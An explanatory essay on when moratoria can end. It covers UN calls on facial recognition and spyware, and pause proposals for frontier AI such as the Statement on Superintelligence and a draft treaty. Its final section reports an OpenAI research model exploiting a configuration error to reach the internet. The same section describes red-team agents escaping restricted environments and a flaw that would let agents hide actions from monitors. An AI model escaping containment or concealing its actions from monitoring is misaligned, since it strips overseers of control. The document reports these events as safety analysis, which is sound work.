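# When can an AI moratorium end? Legal safeguards and technical safety demonstrations as conditions for lifting it

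## What is a conditional moratorium, and what makes up an exit condition?

A moratorium is a temporary halt on an activity. *Pausing Progress*, an article in the American trade magazine *Engineering Inc.*, explains that governments have used moratoria on debt payments, permits and building projects, usually to gain time to investigate, rewrite the rules or deal with a crisis. A conditional moratorium may end only once its exit condition is met, rather than on a set date. Whoever calls for the moratorium sets this condition, which is something that must be true or that somebody must find to be true.

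Two groups have called for conditional moratoria on artificial intelligence. Human-rights bodies want to halt certain uses of AI, above all remote biometric recognition, the identification of people at a distance by face, gait or similar traits. In September 2021, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, recommended a moratorium on its use in public spaces. Researchers and campaigners who fear losing control of AI want to halt the development of the most capable systems. Their best-known recent text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The institute counts 71,390 signatures on the statement, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

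### Ban, fixed delay, licence

A ban does not specify when it should end, although a legislature can always repeal it. The OHCHR report recommends that states ban AI applications that cannot be operated in line with human-rights law, and impose moratoria on other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. The choice depends on whether any safeguard could make the use acceptable. Under this test, social scoring of individuals by governments warrants a ban, while real-time facial recognition warrants a moratorium.

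The label on a proposal is a poor guide to the kind of measure being proposed. Iglesias Keller and Appelman observe in *An anatomy of digital technology bans* that bans on digital technologies rarely amount to complete prohibitions. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the word "prohibition", but *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, reported it as a "Superintelligence Moratorium". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a simple demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in the institute's press release, Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

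The Statement is a moratorium because it has an exit condition, but its signatories seem to disagree about whether that condition could ever be met. In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats safe superintelligence as a research problem, saying that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry holds that superintelligence would by definition be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nothing could satisfy a condition that requires control, and the Statement is in effect a ban.

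A moratorium of fixed length ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned in the meantime. In 1998, for example, the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing this moratorium at their ministerial conferences, held every two years, as IISD's *Online Tariffs* recounts. It lapses if the members do nothing, so those who want to keep it have to win the argument at each renewal. A conditional moratorium continues if nobody acts, which leaves the work of meeting the exit condition to the people who want it to end.

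Some proposals combine the two designs. In March 2019 a group of scientists including the gene-editing pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of heritable gene editing. "We do not mean a permanent ban", they wrote, as quoted by UNAM Global. They wanted a fixed period with no clinical uses at all and said five years "might be appropriate", according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, each country could decide for itself whether to allow them, on conditions that Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* summarises: advance public notice, international discussion, a transparent evaluation of the project and a broad societal consensus.

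A licence permits a particular actor to do a particular thing on stated terms. Under a licensing system, an authority decides case by case who may go ahead, while a moratorium stops everybody until a general condition holds. A moratorium can lead to licensing. In a 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council on new technologies and peaceful assemblies, the High Commissioner recommended that states consider requiring police to get an independent body's authorisation before using facial recognition at an assembly. This requirement resembles a licence, and it is among the recommendations that states are to carry out before ending the moratorium. Police may therefore still need authorisation after the moratorium ends.

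### The five parts of an exit condition

A usable exit condition has a criterion, a rule about what evidence counts, someone who judges whether the criterion has been met, a default for when the answer is in doubt, and a provision on whether the moratorium can be reimposed. "Until it is safe" is a weak exit condition because two people who disagreed about whether it had been met would have no way to settle the matter.

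The criterion is what must be true before the moratorium can end. For remote biometric recognition, the OHCHR report sets three criteria, all of which must be met: compliance with privacy and data protection standards, no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory impacts, and implementation of a set of safeguards from the 2020 report. The Future of Life Institute's Statement sets two, "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The consensus criterion depends on whether scientists agree, so it could be met even if they were wrong, or remain unmet for a safe system if they were still divided.

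Both sets of criteria are also necessary but not sufficient for lifting a halt. The UN moratorium should last "at least until" its conditions hold, and the Statement's prohibition should be "not lifted before" its own conditions do. A government could therefore keep the halt in place after every criterion had been met without contradicting either text.

Evidence covers both the kind of proof that counts and the standard of proof, meaning how sure the decision-maker must be. The two calls give little detail on either. The 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council includes a duty to publish information about the tools' accuracy, which outsiders could use, but the High Commissioner set no error rate below which accuracy problems stop being "significant". The Statement does not explain how anyone would recognise a broad consensus. On public buy-in, the institute released a US poll alongside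 the Statement, and Hardin reports that 64% of respondents did not want superintelligence developed before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Perhaps a poll is the kind of evidence intended, but the Statement sets no threshold for "strong" buy-in and does not specify which country's public has to agree.

Neither text specifies who decides whether its conditions have been met. The OHCHR report requires "the authorities responsible" to be able to demonstrate compliance, but doesn't specify to whom. That could be a parliament, a court, a data protection authority or the interior ministry that runs the police. The conditions require independent oversight bodies to exist, but the High Commissioner did not give them the decision to end the moratorium. A model for independent review already existed. The 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council recommended that an independent and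 transparent panel of experts, free of direct commercial or law-enforcement interests, test new police weapons before use. The OHCHR report recommends no such panel for facial recognition. The Statement likewise gives no institution the task of gauging scientific agreement or public opinion.

Both omissions are understandable. The High Commissioner was addressing every state at once, and their institutions differ. The Statement was written to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a single sentence does that better than a draft treaty would. But anyone who turned either call into law would have to fill the gap, and the resulting law would depend heavily on how they did so.

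The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires the parties to assess whether they need moratoria, bans or other measures against uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), each party decides for itself what is incompatible and which measure to take. A state can therefore end up judging its own police's use of AI. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, and was still not in force in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence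 and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

The default is what happens while nobody knows whether the criterion is met. In both calls, the halt continues, and those who want to resume bear the burden of proof. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Briefing #2* (Owen, Ruths and colleagues, 2020), which sets out conditions for Canada, applies the same default to partial compliance. It recommends that the government keep the moratorium if a system meets the conditions on bias and accuracy but not those on data protection. Where no halt is in force, the activity continues despite the doubt. In the 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the High Commissioner complained that police forces in several countries were still using facial recognition at assemblies, often with weak oversight or none.

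Drafters most easily forget reimposition, and neither call expressly provides for it. The OHCHR report comes nearest with its discussion of human-rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a state or company looks for harm it may cause. The report says due diligence should continue throughout the life of an AI system, and that a use should stop if it proves incompatible with human rights and no one can mitigate the harm. The Council of Europe's explanatory report goes further. It calls for every moratorium or ban to have a review procedure that allows "possible reversal", and it lists the discovery of new unacceptable practices as one reason for a review, which makes sense only if a review can tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

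The value of a power to reimpose a moratorium depends on the technology. A city can switch its cameras off again, although it cannot undo a wrongful arrest. The Statement warns of a loss of human control and possibly extinction, and if that warning is right, ending a halt too early might leave nobody able to restore it. A moratorium on superintelligence therefore has to rely almost entirely on the other four parts of the exit condition.

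### Legal-procedural and technical conditions

Exit conditions fall into two broad types, each with its own vocabulary. A legal-procedural condition concerns laws, institutions and procedures, such as a statute, an oversight body or a right to complain. A technical condition concerns how a system behaves or how well people can control it, and someone has to show by tests or analysis that it is met.

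Most of the legal-procedural conditions come from human-rights law. The main treaty on privacy is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The OHCHR report sets out the test for interfering with that right, which lawyers shorten to legality, necessity and proportionality. For example, a government that wants live facial recognition in its railway stations needs a legitimate purpose and a law that specifies in detail when the police may use the system. There must be no less intrusive method that works equally well, and the harm to the people scanned must not be out of proportion to the aim. Anyone whose rights the system violates must also have an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to have the violation found, stopped and repaired. Some uses will never pass this test, and for those a moratorium would have to become a ban.

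Human-rights law binds states, which must respect rights themselves and protect people from abuses by others, by legislating if necessary. Companies have a weaker "responsibility to respect" human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. This difference matters little for police cameras, since the state is usually the user, but it matters a good deal for the systems that worry the Statement's signatories. Companies build those systems, and human-rights law applies to companies mainly through whatever laws states choose to pass.

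The technical conditions mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary today. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Alignment is separate from ability, and people are alarmed by systems that are very capable but badly aligned. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To measure ability, a tester might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. To measure tendency, the tester might put the model in a situation where cheating would help it succeed and see whether it cheats.

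Real calls for a moratorium mix the legal and technical families of conditions. The UN condition on biometric recognition joins data protection, a legal matter, to accuracy, a technical one. Its requirement about discriminatory impacts is both legal and technical, since it requires measuring how error rates differ between groups and deciding which differences are unlawful. In a 2019 declaration, more than 60 organisations called for legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines to be in place before any further deployment (EPIC, *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition*, 2019). Owen and colleagues regard the legal and technical sides as inseparable. The Statement's demand for public buy-in fits neither family well, because it is a political condition and would become a procedural one only if somebody specified a vote.

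If a moratorium's exit conditions are joined by "and", it lasts until all of them are met, but if they are joined by "or", meeting any one is enough to end it. The High Commissioner also used "or" when supporting a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology in the 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council. That moratorium could end once technical means restrict the tools to lawful uses, or once exports go only to countries where an independent judicial body must authorise the tools' use. An exporting state could therefore end it by meeting the legal condition without solving the technical problem, or the reverse.

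Three questions apply to each of these conditions. Can anyone check whether it holds? Can those who want the halt to end satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose? Can it ever hold so clearly that people who disagreed about the halt would agree that the halt may end? A condition can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, anybody can look up whether a parliament has passed a data protection law, but the law may change little about how the police use their cameras.

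## What do the human-rights calls require before a moratorium ends?

The High Commissioner's 2021 report contains three calls for a moratorium, each with a different exit condition. In paragraph 59(c), OHCHR asks for a halt on high-risk AI systems in general, "unless and until adequate safeguards to protect human rights are in place". In paragraph 59(d), it asks for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces until criteria on data protection, accuracy and discrimination are met. In paragraph 45, which is part of the report's analysis rather than its recommendations, it asks for moratoria on potentially high-risk technology "until it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights".

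Paragraph 59(c) is the easiest to satisfy. A state meets it by putting safeguards in place, such as a statute and a regulator, without having to test any system. Safeguards can be adequate even if some violations still occur. Paragraph 59(d) is harder to satisfy because the authorities must also show how the technology performs.

Taken literally, paragraph 45 sets a condition that no technology could meet. Laws make violations rarer but not impossible, and police can violate someone's rights using even a simple tool such as a notebook. This is one reason some people claim the UN is really asking for a permanent ban. A milder reading is that the system should lead to no violations when police follow the rules for using it. That would make paragraph 45 similar to paragraph 59(c).

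All three conditions apply to live facial recognition, which paragraph 45 gives as its example of potentially high-risk technology. The High Commissioner does not explain which condition takes priority. A government would be sensible to use paragraph 59(d), since it is a recommendation and the most specific of the three, but a campaigner seeking to extend the moratorium could quote paragraph 45.

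The three paragraphs also differ in scope. Paragraph 59(c) covers both sale and use, while paragraph 59(d) covers only use. Under paragraph 59(d) alone, a police force could buy and install a system during the moratorium and argue that the system was not in use.

### The five recommendations from the report on protests

Paragraph 59(d) also requires states to carry out five recommendations from an earlier document, OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020). The High Commissioner wrote them for the policing of peaceful assemblies, and the 2021 report extends them to all public spaces. They are items (i) to (v) of paragraph 53(j), under which states should:

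1. conduct human-rights due diligence before deploying facial recognition devices and throughout the life of the tools;
2. establish effective, independent and impartial oversight, for example by data protection authorities, and consider requiring an independent body's authorisation before each use at an assembly;
3. put in place strict privacy and data protection laws on collecting, keeping, analysing and otherwise processing personal data, including facial templates (the digital representations of faces that the software compares);
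4. ensure transparency about the use of recordings and facial recognition at assemblies, by consulting the public, experts and civil society and by publishing how the authorities acquired the technology, who supplied it and how accurate it is;
5. when they rely on private companies, request that those companies conduct due diligence of their own, and in particular ensure that data protection and non-discrimination requirements are part of the design.

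The list requires states to "establish" oversight but only to "consider" prior authorisation, so a government that considered and rejected it would have complied. A government must also "request" due diligence from its suppliers, which it could do by letter. Due diligence under the first item lasts as long as the tools are in use, so a state can have begun it, but not finished it, by the day the moratorium ends.

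Just above this list, in paragraph 53(h), the High Commissioner tells states never to use facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly, and sets no condition for ending that rule. Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors* reports that a later UN toolkit for police contains the same rule. A moratorium and a permanent prohibition therefore apply to the same setting. One way to reconcile them would be to let police, once the moratorium ends, search a crowd for someone suspected of a serious crime but not identify the peaceful protesters around that person. However, live facial recognition has to process every face in view to find one person, as OHCHR points out.

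Necessity, proportionality and effective remedy appear in recommendations 59(b) and 59(g), which apply whether or not a moratorium is in force. The exit conditions in paragraph 59(d) do not include them. Meeting those conditions therefore makes it possible to use the technology again, but each use must still pass the human-rights test. Due diligence links the exit conditions to that test, and it can oblige a state to abandon a use even after the moratorium has ended.

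### The calls on surveillance tools, 2019 to 2026

The UN Human Rights Council's *Surveillance and human rights* (2019) made the first of these UN calls, which concerned spyware and similar tools for watching particular people. David Kaye wrote it as the Council's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert appointed to report on that subject. He described an industry of more than five hundred companies, and governments that used its products against journalists, activists and opposition figures.

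His condition for ending the moratorium varies between passages. In the introduction, the halt on sales lasts until rigorous safeguards "guarantee" that governments and others use the tools legitimately. The formal recommendation to states requires only that "a human rights-compliant safeguards regime is in place", though it covers use and servicing as well as sale. The press release, Freedex's *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2019), refers to regulatory frameworks that comply with human rights. A government could pass a compliant statute long before anyone could guarantee that its intelligence service would use the tools legitimately.

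Unlike the later calls on facial recognition, Kaye's names a standard of proof. He said companies should stop selling until they have provided "convincing evidence" of sufficient measures on due diligence, transparency and accountability. He applied the same phrase to the moratorium on export licences, which could end by either a technical or a judicial route. He did not say who must be convinced, but he saw no reason to take companies at their word.

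He was more exact about what the companies must do. His ten minimum requirements include contract clauses that forbid abusive uses, regular audits with published findings, a complaints procedure with independent assessment, and "kill switches" that shut a product down when someone misuses it. He also said exporting states should refuse a licence to any company that does not regularly demonstrate compliance, so companies would have to keep doing this after the moratorium ended.

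In April 2022, Costa Rica became the first state to support a moratorium on the spyware trade. A year after the 2021 report, the UN human rights office repeated its request for moratoria on hacking tools and on biometric surveillance of the public, according to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*.

As Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, Ní Aoláin (2023), in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, adopted the condition from paragraph 59(d) almost word for word. Her footnote cites the right document, but her text attributes the five recommendations to the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression instead of the High Commissioner, who wrote them. A reader who followed the attribution to Kaye's report would find that paragraph 53 concerns local control over police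 purchases and has no item (j). This minor error shows a weakness of defining an exit condition by reference to another text.

On spyware, Ní Aoláin went further than Kaye. She did not rule out that states might come to see a permanent ban as justified, and she treated regulation as either a step towards a ban or a way to make one unnecessary. She also said the software itself must let users select the data they want instead of copying everything automatically, and must not automatically open up the target's contacts. It must also keep a permanent, uneditable record of each action that identifies the producer and the customer, so that a judge can trace an abuse. In her view, spyware without these features cannot comply with human rights, however tightly a state regulates it. These technical requirements serve a legal purpose, because courts need records to review how spyware was used.

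UN experts addressed surveillance again in 2026. JURIST's *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies* reports that, in a joint statement ahead of RightsCon, a digital-rights summit planned for May, they said intrusive surveillance tools were "often incompatible" with human-rights obligations and called for stronger safeguards. The word "often" leaves room for some uses to be compatible. In June, Gina Romero, the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, presented a report to the Council on how surveillance discourages people from organising and protesting (summarised in Ghosh, 2026, *On the State's Radar*). That month the Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism also issued a position paper on facial recognition in policing, counter-terrorism and national security (listed by Nexa, 2026).

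### Accuracy and bias

The exit condition in paragraph 59(d) includes two technical issues, accuracy and discriminatory impact, that legislators cannot settle by passing a law. Suppose a city wants live facial recognition at its main railway station, where 100,000 passengers pass the cameras each day. The software turns each face into a template and compares it with the templates on a police watchlist. It only estimates the probability that two faces belong to the same person. According to OHCHR, the system's users choose how high that probability must be before the system reports a match.

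Suppose the software scans about 100,000 passengers a day at the station and wrongly reports a match for one in a thousand. Five people on the watchlist come through each day, and it spots four of them. It then produces 104 alerts a day, of which 100 are wrong. Whether this is a "significant" accuracy problem depends on what the police do next. If an officer compares two photographs and dismisses the alert, a mistake takes a few seconds to correct, but if officers stop and search every passenger the software flags, they search a hundred innocent people a day. The police could raise the threshold for reporting a match and cut the false alerts to ten, but the system might then spot only two of the five wanted people. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the threshold at which it was measured.

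An average can also hide discrimination. The 2020 report notes that facial recognition has been less accurate for women and for dark-skinned people. Suppose 20,000 of the station's passengers belong to a minority for whom the error rate is three in a thousand, while the rate for the other 80,000 is one in two thousand. The overall rate is one in a thousand, but 60 of the 100 false alerts involve minority passengers, who are each six times as likely as other passengers to be wrongly flagged. No one could notice this unless the authorities published error rates for each group.

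Better software could narrow that gap without removing every discriminatory impact. If the police mostly put members of one minority on the watchlist, a system with equal error rates would still direct their attention at that minority. Kaye cited credible reporting that the Chinese government used facial recognition to pick out Uighurs by their appearance and keep records of their movements. Greater accuracy would make that practice worse. INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties organisations, argues in *Policing FRT* that the risks to rights would multiply if police systems were accurate all the time, because people would lose their anonymity in public. On this view, accuracy is worth demanding but can never be enough to justify ending a moratorium. Paragraph 59(d) supports that view by making accuracy only one of several conditions that must all be met.

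### The human-rights test at the station

Suppose the city has met the conditions in paragraph 59(d) and the moratorium has ended. Its police want to run the system all day and compare every passenger with a list of "persons of interest", relying on a general power to keep order in public places. The plan still has to pass the test for interfering with privacy.

It fails on legality because no law specifies in detail when the police may scan faces. Kaye gives the equivalent rule for restrictions on free expression: people must be able to find the law and adjust their conduct to it, and the law must not give officials unfettered discretion. Passengers cannot learn anything about face scanning from a power to keep order, and "persons of interest" can mean anyone the police choose. The city needs a statute that specifies who may go on the watchlist, who decides, when the cameras may run and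 how long the police may keep the data. The statute must also comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so one that clearly allowed the police to scan anyone for any reason would still fail.

The interference must also serve a legitimate aim. Finding a missing child or people wanted for violent crimes qualifies, but tracking the mayor's opponents does not. Governments often appeal to national security, and Kaye would limit that ground to cases where the interest of the whole nation is at stake, not just that of a government or a power group. Few plans probably fail this part of the test, since the police can describe almost anything as protecting public order. It is useful mainly because it puts the aim in writing, and the rest of the test depends on that aim. Suppose the city chooses to look for people wanted for violent crimes.

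Necessity has two parts. The city must first determine whether the system can achieve the aim, which requires evidence that wanted people pass through the station and that the cameras find them. It must then rule out any less invasive method that would work as well. Officers could, for example, visit the suspects' known addresses or search recorded footage after a crime. In the test for free expression, the state must prove that it has chosen the least intrusive instrument. The same rule here would require the police to try the alternatives or explain why they would not work.

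The city can make "the same effectiveness" easier or harder for other methods to achieve by how it defines its aim. Several methods could help it arrest people wanted for violent crimes, but only live facial recognition can recognise those people the moment they enter the station. If the city adopts that narrower aim, its plan passes almost by definition, so a reviewer should hold it to the broader aim of arresting them.

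A necessary measure can still be disproportionate, and at the station the harm extends well beyond the hundred false alerts. The system processes the faces of 100,000 people a day, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to look for. Some of them may stop travelling to demonstrations or to meetings they would rather keep private. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that research by Romero and UK-based academics, which drew on testimony from 152 activists, concluded that surveillance has become a systemic threat to democracy. Such evidence makes proportionality harder to satisfy, because it shows harm to people the system never flags.

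The city's assessment must also include the ordinary cameras, ticket records and phone tracking it already has, because the 2021 report requires states to consider the cumulative effect of their measures. The report gives two examples of measures that fail: a blanket duty on telecommunications companies to keep everyone's communications data, and compulsory biometric identification for people on welfare who are offered no alternative. The station's scanning resembles both, since it covers everybody and many commuters have no other way to get to work.

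The police could strengthen their case by running the cameras only when they have specific information that a dangerous suspect is about to travel, keeping the watchlist short, and immediately deleting the data of anyone not on it. Proportionality is a matter of judgement, so two careful reviewers could accept the same facts and disagree about whether these limits are enough.

Even a proportionate measure must leave the essence of the right untouched, however important its aim. The High Commissioner does not define the essence of privacy, though a footnote cites an EU ruling that generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises it. A few hours of scanning at one station probably would not compromise it, but a network that let the police follow any person through the whole city might, because nobody could move about unobserved. The danger is that the city could build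 this network one station at a time without ever having to justify the whole. Ní Aoláin describes a similar pattern in counter-terrorism, where states introduce a technology for exceptional cases and later use it routinely.

Even when the interference itself is justified, the state has separate duties to provide independent oversight and an effective remedy. An inspector who reports to the chief of police is not independent. The 2021 report calls for oversight bodies with real enforcement powers and adequate resources, so the city's data protection authority should be able to order the cameras off and have enough staff to find out when it should. In the 2020 report, the High Commissioner also preferred that a judicial body authorise facial recognition at assemblies. Kaye regarded judicial authorisation as necessary but insufficient, because the public should have a say before the police buy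 the equipment. His model was an ordinance in Oakland, California, that provides for public notice, consultation and regular reports on surveillance purchases.

People can seek a remedy only if they know what has happened to them. A passenger whom officers wrongly search at the barrier can complain, but someone who has been on the watchlist by mistake for a year may never find out. Kaye observed that victims of surveillance very rarely win in national courts, because many do not know about it, some learn of it after the deadline for a claim, and proving who was responsible is expensive. The station therefore needs signs that tell passengers about the scanning, and the police should notify people on the list once this no longer endangers an investigation. Passengers also need a right to see and correct their data, and a court or other body that can order deletion and compensation.

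After all these changes, the police would have a much smaller system than the one they asked for, and they might have none. OHCHR states that the necessity and proportionality tests can lead to the conclusion that a state must not take a measure at all. If a reviewer reached that conclusion about the station, better software or a stronger regulator would not fix the problem, and the cameras would have to stay off even after the moratorium ended.

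## What do the frontier AI calls require before a pause ends?

No treaty or court has settled when a frontier AI model is safe enough to build, so people who call for a pause have to propose their own conditions for ending it. Some want scientists and the public to agree before a pause ends. Others want developers to demonstrate their safeguards each time models reach a new level of ability. AI companies have also paused their own work, on terms they set themselves.

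### The 2023 letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

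The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where it is the strictest standard of proof. The rest of the exit condition was much looser. The signatories did not say whether the pause should continue if the protocols were unfinished after six months, or who would declare it over. These gaps did not matter in practice, because the leading laboratories kept training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a condition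 that depends on research results can be met during a pause only if the existing models are advanced enough to provide the evidence.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. No company had to stop in 2024, but each accepted that it might have to stop later, until safeguards brought the risk back under its threshold. The commitments were voluntary and set no common threshold. Each company would judge its own models, although it was supposed to take advice from governments and other outsiders when setting its thresholds.

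### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets no minimum period. It has two criteria for ending the pause, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but it gives no numerical threshold for either and doesn't specify who decides whether they have been met.

In the press release, Hardin words the first criterion differently, saying the prohibition would last until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". Hardin's version depends on the technology itself, whereas the Statement requires scientists to agree on a prediction that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". That prediction also covers what the people building the system will do. If scientists agreed that a safe design exists but doubted that a company in a hurry would follow it, the Statement's criterion would not be met. One signatory, the former US security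 official Jon Wolfsthal, wants a stricter standard, under which developers and their funders "know" that the technology cannot escape human control. Scientists could reach a broad consensus with much less certainty than that.

Public buy-in is a political condition, and the institute's poll shows how much measured support depends on the question asked. Besides the 64% who wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement, Hardin reports that 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the last figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that group presumably includes people with no firm opinion. A government that wanted to end the prohibition could also choose a question likely to produce the answer it wanted.

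The two criteria also overlap, because the 64% tied their view to what scientists think, so a scientific consensus might change some of their minds. It would do less to persuade people who object to losing their jobs or liberties, two of the harms listed in the press release, because a perfectly controllable system could still cause those losses.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what the Statement's prohibition could look like as a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

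- an alignment research field with a "years-long track record" of solving alignment-related problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a globally monitored project to develop AI "with due caution".

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. The conditions "may include" these items, and the details "remain open to debate".

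The track record is the hardest of the four conditions to interpret. During the halt, researchers could build a record only on the weaker systems the treaty allows. Yet Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Even a perfect record on weaker systems would therefore leave open the most important question, which is whether alignment would hold at those advanced levels. The fourth condition may be partly a response to this, since under it the halt would end in a single supervised project rather than a return to open competition.

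Their definition of superintelligence restricts the evidence further. It covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The evidence would therefore have to show that the system would never try to do so, because a system shown to lack the ability would not count as superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They write that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Leaders can shorten a long halt if the problem turns out to be easier than expected. They are wary of the popular idea that a brief pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research. The first systems able to help might not do the research well enough, and nobody could be confident that they were aligned or under control.

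### How the draft treaty would end

The four conditions come from the paper's discussion of the treaty. In the draft text, the article on duration provides only that the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", and the article on revision leaves amendments to an Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus.

Legally, ending the halt is a political decision that requires only the agreement of two governments. They could end it even if none of the four conditions, which are mostly technical, had been met, and either could refuse even if all of them had. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them.

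The halt could also end gradually, through changes to the draft's limits on training. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. Some models from 2025 already exceeded the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that amount. A technical body could raise the limits, subject to a veto by either council member, and could use evaluations of permitted models to judge whether to change them. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology. Every three years, a conference of all the parties would review how the agreement was working.

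The technical body's head could change the limits alone for up to thirty days, but only where waiting would create a security risk. In practice, this makes tightening the rules quicker than loosening them. The limits may need tightening as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft restricts research on algorithms to prevent this, but if some of that research continued anyway, the technical body would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the halt equally strict.

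They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit the computation used in training because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A government that lost patience with the halt could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The remaining parties could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence, using military force as a last resort.

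### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, while these proposals were still not implemented, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of the models on 1 October.

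Before OpenAI resumed training, it set teams of AI agents to attack its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

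The pause therefore ended after a test, which is more than the 2023 letter or the Statement specified. But OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself, and it did not explain what it had done until 23 October, three weeks after restarting. It reported no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding their activity from the company's monitors. That wording does not rule out a route that would take some effort or that the monitors would notice.

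The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

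The test also concerned containment more than alignment. It covered whether agents could get out and whether anyone would notice, but not why a model had used the opening. Passing the test may be a reasonable condition for restarting an experiment in a sealed environment, though it would be a weak one for releasing the model.

In late September, OpenAI also dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, after it did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A company that shelves a model doesn't need an exit condition, because it can train and release another one instead.

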